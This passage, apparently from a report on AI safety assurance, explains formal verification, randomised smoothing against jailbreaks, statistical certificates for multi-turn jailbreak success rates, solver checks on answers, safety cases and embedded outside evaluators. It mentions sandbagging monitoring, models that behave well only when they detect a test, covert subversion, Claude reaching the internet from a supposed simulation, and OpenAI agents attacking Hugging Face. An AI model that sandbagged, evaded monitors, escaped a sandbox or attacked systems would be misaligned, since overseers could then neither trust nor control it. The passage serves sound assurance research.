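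Even a proof here doesn't show that the classifier handles every rewording, because a new one might fall outside the box. A counterexample doesn't show that the classifier mishandles any real sentence either, since most points in the box may not correspond to one. The proof covers the classifier, which has only about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces the numbers. Scale is one difficulty, and specifying which inputs to cover is another. "Every transfer between £1,000 and £2,000" is easy to write as a range of numbers, but nobody knows how to write "every way of asking about fees" like that.

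Verification software can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers, so a proof may not hold for inputs very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

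### Averaging over altered inputs

Randomised smoothing works with much larger models because it treats the model as a black box. It builds a new system that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common output. It certifies that small changes to the input can't alter the new system's output, but it doesn't prove anything about the original model.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) traces the standard version to 2019 work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which added random noise to images. Words can't be changed by small amounts in the same way, since there is nothing halfway between "fee" and "free", so versions for text hide, delete or replace words at random.

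Suppose the bank has a filter that flags attempts to make the assistant move money without asking. The filter makes many copies of each message, hides each word with a probability of 80 percent, and runs a classifier on what is left. For one malicious message, the classifier flags 99 percent of the copies. An attacker then replaces three words. In 51.2 percent of copies (0.8 to the third power), all three replacements are hidden, so the classifier receives the same text as before. The attacker can change the verdict on at most the other 48.8 percent. The classifier still flags at least 50.2 percent of copies, a majority, so no choice of three replacement words can get the message past the filter, but this guarantee fails if the attacker replaces four.

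However, the classifier gets only about four words of a twenty-word message, and flagging 99 percent of such fragments is hard. Hiding only half the words would make classification easier, but a single replaced word would then be visible in half the copies. The flagged share could fall from 99 to 49 percent, so the filter couldn't guarantee anything.

The bank also has to estimate the 99 percent by sampling. If the classifier flags all 1,000 sampled copies, then by the rule of three the true share is at least 99.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That takes 1,000 runs of the classifier for one message. *CluCERT* (2025), which tries to make smoothing more efficient, notes that such repetition takes a lot of computation when the classifier is a large language model.

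*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a smoothed detector built on GPT-4o tolerates changes to an average of 2.02 tokens in AdvBench's harmful requests. That number is small, but it is fairly close to the paper's estimate of how many tokens someone can change before a request means something else. Replacing one word turns "how do I build a bomb" into "how do I build a boat", and a useful detector has to give those two requests different verdicts.

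So the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. A paraphrase may replace every word and keep the meaning, and smoothing guarantees nothing about the model's answer to that paraphrase. For the bank, smoothing would be more useful against typing errors and small deliberate edits than as evidence that the assistant answers equivalent questions the same way.

Smoothing is also harder to apply to a model that writes sentences instead of choosing between labels, because it requires a way to decide which sentences count as the same answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses another classifier to decide this, and its guarantee requires a known upper bound on that classifier's error rate.

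### Certificates over prompts and conversations

Other certificates bound how often a random input causes a failure, rather than covering every input. Some combine a proof about each prompt with sampling over prompts. Software can calculate the exact probability of a particular answer from the model's token probabilities. If the answers examined so far include wrong fees with a total probability of 30 percent and right ones with 60 percent, the chance of a wrong fee is between 30 and 40 percent, because the answers making up the other 10 percent could be right or wrong.

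*BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed bounds of this kind for individual prompts. There are too many prompts to examine them all, so it samples 300 per task and reports statistical bounds for the rest. For each of five open models, it found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the prompts in an adversarial privacy test were risky.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues apply the statistical part to whole conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025). They took 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write related but less openly harmful questions, and kept 100. They then linked questions with similar meanings.

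A conversation is a random walk through these questions. In one version the walk follows the links, and in another it must also end near the harmful goal. An adaptive version tends to move towards the goal after the model answers and away from it after a refusal. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each goal and each version. GPT-4o judged whether any answer in a conversation gave away the harmful information, and the researchers used the Clopper-Pearson method to compute a 95 percent interval from the number of conversations that did. The table shows the median interval for the adaptive version.

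| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% |

The lowest interval, 0 to 7.1 percent, is what the method gives for 50 conversations without a failure. The calculation is the same as for the bank's 520 sessions, but with a smaller sample and a two-sided interval. The researchers add a precise description of the population, so that anyone can draw another sample from it and check the result. The adaptive version causes no statistical problem, because each conversation starts afresh and counts as one trial.

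The certified interval limits the average failure rate over conversations drawn by the stated recipe. One hundred questions allow about nine billion sequences of five different questions, and the interval doesn't rule out a sequence that fails every time. Wang and colleagues accept this, and think it is possible to find a catastrophic conversation for any language model. The interval also doesn't cover questions outside the hundred, which an attacker can write. If GPT-4o misses some harmful answers, the true failure rates are higher than the certified ones.

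The lower limits are arguably more valuable than the upper ones. DeepSeek-R1's median lower limit of 54.3 percent in cybercrime shows that its failures there don't depend on a few unlucky prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that in 157 of 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and version, DeepSeek-R1's lower limit was more than five points above its failure rate on single questions, but it was that far above the rate for fixed five-question conversations in only 22. Most of the difference from single questions may therefore come from giving the model several chances to fail, as in Cisco's results.

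More sampling narrows the intervals. *Lumos* (2025), a system for writing and running such specifications, includes three-turn conversations with 1,000 samples each, which lowers the upper limit to 0.37 percent when no sample fails. A certificate can also cover a model together with its safeguards. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of unsafe output from a guarded system and selects settings that keep that risk below a chosen level.

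Guarantees for single turns weaken quickly when a tester multiplies them over a long conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by sorting conversations into modes and separately bounding what happens within a mode and when the conversation moves to another. Its bounds depend on how well the modes describe real conversations.

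These methods also need independent trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its guarantees can fail if repeated answers to the same prompt influence one another, as happens when a service stores an answer and reuses it.

### Proofs built from an understanding of the model

Interval bounds use no knowledge of how a network works. Researchers who have that knowledge may be able to prove more with less computation.

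Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list. Suppose, for example, that each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible lists, and running the model on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is. If researchers know that the model gives each number a weight that depends mostly on its size, then copies the number with the most weight, they can instead check for each pair of numbers whether the larger one gets enough extra weight. This takes only 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, but the proof then has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out.

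In the experiments, more understanding led to shorter proofs of a minimum accuracy. The strength of the bound also served as a test of the explanation, because a proof based on a poor explanation has to allow for larger errors. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it can grade an explanation of a model's mechanism without relying on a few well-chosen examples.

The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. A trained network contains many small irregularities with no pattern anyone can describe. A proof has to assume that they all push the answer in the worst direction, although they mostly cancel out. The fraud-scoring network had the same problem when its bound went from 4 to 8 to 16.

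Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer models on a toy task, and later work is still narrow. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extracts the part of a model responsible for one behaviour and turns claims about it into statements that a solver can check over a finite set of task inputs. The main obstacle to covering a commercial assistant is its size. Anthropic has also recently turned away from complete explanations, which makes it less likely that compact proofs will cover such a model soon.

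### Checking the answers instead of the model

The bank could also check each answer before a customer sees it, without proving anything about the model. Software translates the answer into a fixed formal vocabulary, and a program called a solver checks whether the translated answer, the customer's record and the rules can all be true at once.

For example, an adviser on an invented welfare benefit might use only four propositions: the claimant works at least 16 hours a week, has savings above the limit, cares for a child, and is eligible. Nobody with savings above the limit is eligible. Anyone else is eligible if and only if they work less than 16 hours a week or care for a child. These rules allow eight of the 16 possible combinations of true and false.

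One claimant's record shows that she works 20 hours and has savings below the limit. Two combinations remain, one in which she cares for a child and is eligible, and one in which she does not care for a child and is ineligible. The solver tests a draft answer by counting how many of these combinations make it true and how many make it false.

| Draft answer | Makes it true | Makes it false | Result |
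|---|---|---|---|
| "Your savings are above the limit." | 0 | 2 | Contradicts the record |
| "You are eligible." | 1 | 1 | Not settled |
| "If you care for a child, you are eligible." | 2 | 0 | Follows from the record and the rules |

A system that blocks only contradictions would stop the savings answer but send "You are eligible." That answer creates the problem Burley's respondent faced, because it implies that the claimant cares for a child. When she mentions next week that she has no children, the adviser has to contradict either her or its earlier answer.

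The system is safer if it sends only answers that follow from the record and the rules, and asks a question when they don't settle something. Every answer is then true in all the remaining combinations, so no two answers can conflict. This holds within and across sessions as long as the record and the rules stay the same, and it holds whatever the model drafts, so nobody has to test the model to establish it. The closed vocabulary makes this possible, as in the example with three propositions. If the claimant asks about something outside that vocabulary, such as when the office closes, the system must either refuse to answer or send something the solver hasn't checked.

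The translation is the weak point. Suppose the model writes "You should be fine to apply." A translator might treat this as a claim that the user is eligible, or as no claim. If the translation is wrong, the solver gives a correct verdict on the wrong statement. A verdict that matches the expected one doesn't prove the translation was right, because some mistranslations leave the verdict unchanged. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions separate research on detecting these.

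*Position* (2026), which favours such checkers, argues that a language model can do the translating without undermining the guarantee, as long as a sound solver makes the final decision, whereas a language model acting as judge gives only a probabilistic guarantee. This holds for the formal statement, but customers read the sentence, so the bank still has to measure how often the translation is wrong, which it can do only by testing.

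Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the product uses a language model to translate written policies into a formal language for solvers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure.

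"Up to" makes this a best case, and a buyer most needs to know how many wrong answers the product lets through, which the figure doesn't show. Suppose an adviser gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. If the product recognises 99 percent of the correct answers, it will wrongly question 95 of them, but it could let through 5 of the wrong answers or 250. AWS also promises "provable assurance", though since a solver's logic is exact, the missing 1 percent presumably comes from the translation or the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

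The product doesn't block anything, either. AWS explains in its documentation that the checks work in "detect mode" only. They return findings, and the customer's own software decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask for clarification, so a company could check every answer and still send the ones that fail.

Stricter checking usually makes a model somewhat less helpful. *PL-Guard* (2026) has a language model estimate how likely an exchange is to have certain features, then applies logical rules to the estimates. Compared with an ordinary AI judge, it sharply reduced unsafe answers on a standard test but also refused more harmless requests.

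Actions are easier to check than words because the model already has to express them in a fixed format. A request to move £200 between accounts, for example, needs no translation. LEANGUARD checks each proposed action against a policy, the state of the system and the history so far, using a procedure that its developers have proved correct. The bank could use a checker like this to enforce the rule that the assistant always asks before moving money. The checker would reject any transfer unless the log showed that the customer had pressed a "confirm" button. If customers could also confirm by typing "go on then", the software would again have to translate words into a form it could check. The guarantee covers only the policy as written and depends on the inputs that the system trusts, so it wouldn't help if someone had tampered with the log.

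### Are guarantees a realistic goal for advanced AI?

Some researchers want developers to rely on proofs much more as AI becomes more powerful. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls them "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks). Its argument depends partly on AI making proofs easy to write. People would not need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a simple program can check the proof.

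*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a more detailed plan with three parts: a specification of what counts as safe, a model of the world that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a verifier that establishes that the AI meets the specification within that model. If a full proof isn't possible, the plan allows weaker guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier can check the AI's output instead of its internals, so the plan could work for a system that nobody understands. This is an advantage over testing if a model might behave well only when it detects a test, because a verifier placed between the model and the world checks every action.

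The hope that AI will make verification easier has some support, because AI has made it easier to build a good verifier, though not yet to verify large models. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it came second in the verification contest. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but it proved only 111 of the 200 transformer properties, fewer than the winner.

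The benefits checker can stop a contradiction without predicting what the model will write. It is therefore too strong to claim that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour because "you just don't know what it will do", an objection that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects from earlier writers. General impossibility results, such as the one in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), show that some true statements have no proof in a given system, but they leave open whether the useful ones can be proved.

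A more serious objection in the same collection is that a proof concerns an algorithm, which is a logical object, while people use a physical machine that may not match it. Several of the incidents in which Claude reached the internet from a supposed simulation began with a configuration error. A proof that the simulation software allowed no outside access would not have ruled out these incidents if it assumed the correct configuration.

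The hardest problem is probably specifying what to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that formal verification needs a description of the system, a description of its environment and the property itself, all in a formal language. For the fraud-scoring network, each can be written in one line. For a general assistant, the environment includes everyone who talks to it, and the property might be "does no serious harm". A world model detailed enough to predict harm from any conversation would itself need testing, which would face the same problems of coverage and unseen cases as testing the assistant.

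*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but that current methods can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. It still recommends research on formal verification, including work on proving properties of the code that AI writes and of the software that contains the AI.

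Software that limits what an agent can do seems the right place to start with proofs, because its specifications are far simpler than those of a conversation. A developer might prove that an agent can't send data outside its sandbox, or that no payment leaves an account without a recorded confirmation, even if the agent tries to get around these limits. Protecting customers from bad advice requires a different method, since nobody has yet formally defined bad advice.

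## What developers, auditors and regulators may claim from a test

The bank has to decide whether customers may use its assistant, even though nobody can prove that it will give good advice. It bases that decision on test results, customer records, engineering checks and assumptions. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, engineers set out their evidence and assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

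### A short safety case

Suppose the bank wants to claim that "this assistant does not contradict its stated policy in customer conversations", where the policy is its published list of fees and rules. The 520 clean sessions don't support this, because the readers looked only for answers that contradicted each other. An assistant that told every customer that a £3 transfer costs £5 would have passed. To support the claim, the readers have to check the transcripts again, this time against the policy. Suppose they do, and again find no contradictions.

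A sample also cannot support a claim as strong as "does not." The bank can instead argue, in seven steps, that fewer than 1 percent of customer conversations with build 4.2 contradict the policy.

| Step | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The policy is clear and doesn't contradict itself. | Staff check the rules, perhaps with a solver. | Other evidence |
| 2. The readers recognise most contradictions of the policy. | They found 45 of 50 that a colleague had planted in transcripts. | Testing |
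| 3. Fewer than 1 percent of sessions like those in the test contain a contradiction. | They found none in 520 sessions. | Testing |
| 4. Customers' conversations are like the test sessions. | Customer records show similar subjects, languages and lengths. | Other evidence, and partly an assumption |
| 5. The assistant treats testers and customers alike. | The bank has no direct evidence. | Assumption |
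| 6. Customers get the system that the bank tested. | Release logs show no changes. | Other evidence |
| 7. A contradiction in up to 1 percent of conversations is acceptable. | The bank weighs the cost of mistakes against the benefits. | A decision |

Steps 2 and 3 have to be combined because the readers may have missed some contradictions. They catch at least 78 percent of contradictions, and the contradictions they would catch appear in at most 0.71 percent of sessions, each with 97.5 percent confidence. Dividing 0.71 percent by 0.78 gives an upper limit of about 0.9 percent on the share of sessions that contain a contradiction. The chances of error in the two figures add up to at most 5 percent, so this limit holds with at least 95 percent confidence, provided that the planted contradictions were as hard to spot as real ones.

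That is just under the 1 percent in the claim. At a million conversations a day, it still allows about 9,000 contradictions daily, so the bank still has to make the decision in step 7, which no test can settle.

More test sessions would lower the limit in step 3 but would not help with steps 4 and 5. A random sample of real conversations would make both steps largely unnecessary, but the bank can't collect one until customers are using the assistant. The bank could first write a safety case for a trial with 1 percent of customers, then use the results in the safety case for the remaining customers.

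Kaur suggests catching overconfident safety cases by calculating the most confidence each kind of evidence can contribute. A case that claimed more than the combined maximum would be unsound. But nobody has worked out how to combine evidence as different as a clean test result and an expert's opinion, and Kaur isn't sure the idea would work on real cases.

### Kaur's reporting template

Before a clean result enters a safety case, Kaur wants developers to fill in a template with 22 fields, once for each model and category of harm. The main ones might look like this for the bank:

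| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Category of harm | Answers that contradict the published policy |
| Procedure | Thirty-minute sessions with paid testers |
| Trial unit | One session |
| Trials and failures | 520 and 0 |
| Likeness of results within groups | Assumed to be zero, because each session had a different tester and a randomly drawn subject |
| Upper limit at 95 percent confidence | 0.57 percent, before any correction for the readers' mistakes |
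| Chance of exposing a fault in a faulty system | 17 of 20, for a planted fault about overdraft fees |
| Chance of reporting a fault in an acceptable system | Not measured |
| Strongest claim supported | The odds of a 0.5 percent failure rate over a 1 percent rate have risen more than tenfold |

The last entry depends on which failure rates the bank cares about. If they are 0.1 percent or lower, 520 clean sessions support only the upper limit.

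Other fields cover how results change when testers reword their prompts or use new types of attack. In the final field, the developer should state whether the failure may be too rare for any feasible number of clean trials to provide much evidence about it. If so, the developer should also name the other evidence it relies on. For unauthorised transfers, the bank could cite the checker that rejects any transfer without a recorded confirmation.

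Kaur seems too optimistic in saying that developers already hold all the data the template needs. The bank would have to run new tests to learn how often its procedure reports a fault in an acceptable system. The counts, the trial unit and the upper limit, though, take almost no effort to report.

Developers have often left out even the exact counts of failures and trials. The nine public documents that Kaur reviewed date from 2023 to May 2025 and cover models including GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and Claude Opus 4. Only one result in them had exact counts of both. It must be the Claude 2 figure of four flagged prompts in 328, since the Claude 2 document is among the nine. None of the documents reported how strongly results within a group of prompts were related. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it is too old to show what developers do now. But exact counts are clearly practical, since the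 UK AI Security Institute gave them in October 2026 for its replays of the Mythos 5 attack.

### How developers word a clean result

In the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic states that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging." This fills in only part of the template. The statement names the category and the procedure and reports no failures, but it omits the number of trials and how often the monitoring catches a model known to sandbag. Anthropic is still careful to report only what the monitoring found, and doesn't claim that the model never sandbags.

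OpenAI's wording for a set of claims about its own models is bolder. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that OpenAI has asked an outside group, Apollo Research, to assess. They concern subversion, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. "Training did not incentivize subversion."
2. "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion."
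3. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use."
4. "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable."

These are claims for Apollo to examine, not yet results, but they already resemble the steps of a safety case. The first claim needs evidence about what training rewarded, which conversations with the finished model cannot supply. Adversarial testing bears directly on the second. In the template's terms, "strong" would need a number, such as the share of planted subversive models that the same tests expose. The third depends on records of use, and a clean record is weak evidence unless the fourth claim, which needs positive controls, is also true.

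A more modest version of the second claim would be "We observed no subversion in n independent campaigns, and the same procedure exposed k of m models trained to subvert." Anyone could then use these figures to work out how much the result should change their mind.

Precise wording matters partly because readers tend to mistake a description of testing for a promise. CSET gives the example of "we will red-team this AI model for safety", which describes an attempt to measure safety, but people often take it to mean that the model will be safe afterwards.

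### What the law and official guidance require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, so the duty doesn't cover whether a bank's assistant quotes consistent fees.

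The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later, and models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act sets no number of trials and no acceptable failure rate. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, requires more of companies that sign its safety chapter. They agree to explain why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and when that explanation would stop holding, which amounts to a safety case. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The Code treats adequate sample sizes and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation but leaves companies to decide the numbers, including whether 300 clean trials are enough or 30,000 are needed.

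The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains.

Official advice on statistics is recent. At CSET's workshop in December 2024, participants agreed that red-teaming had no established best practices, and CSET suggested that NIST publish some. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued draft guidance on automated benchmarks, recommending that testers report uncertainty and qualify their claims. A NIST report the next month distinguished a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population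 they represent. For example, if the bank's assistant passes forty set questions, its observed failure rate on those forty is zero. If the forty are a random sample of what customers ask, its failure rate on customers' questions could still be as high as 7.2 percent. Both documents are voluntary. They cover benchmarks, so they give little help with tests in which an expert chooses each question after reading the last answer.

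### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. The first arrangements followed in October and November, and they differ a great deal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements at OpenAI, and thezvi quotes further terms.

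| Assessor | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | It reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report. | It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. |
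| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records. | It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with selected models. | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

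OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names two more assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

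The rule on conversations could greatly affect what Apollo reports about test results. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team reran a test until it showed no problems. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

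These terms were contested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

A company can redact much of the evidence even when it can't change the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes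 METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies speed up too. Readers can at least see that evidence is missing, and METR lists the kinds it could not discuss.

### What independence can and can't fix

Selective reporting is the weakness that outside assessors are best placed to fix. Suppose a system fails in 1 percent of sessions, and its developer runs five separate tests of 100 sessions each. Any one test has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing, but there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of the five finds nothing. The developer could publish only that test and mislead readers without stating anything false. An assessor with the records of all five would notice the omission. Kaur also recommends that developers publicly register their sampling plan and decision rule before testing, which would protect readers even without an assessor.

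Outsiders can also publicly dispute a company's interpretation of its evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Kaur thinks independent evaluators should above all judge whether a test is large and varied enough to support the claim a company bases on it. Transluce's pilot comes closest to this because it reviews the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests.

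A clean result in 520 sessions gives a limit of 0.57 percent whether the developer or an outsider runs them. A model can detect either test, and an update makes both results out of date. Deep access may help assessors deal with the detection problem if it lets them examine the model's internal activity, as the successful teams in the blind audit could.

Assessors also need enough time. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

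The assessors are not fully independent either, because the companies choose them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

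Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic concern that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A completed template would help make claims checkable, because an auditor can compare "no failures in 520 sessions" with the transcripts, but it wouldn't provide the missing methods of measurement.
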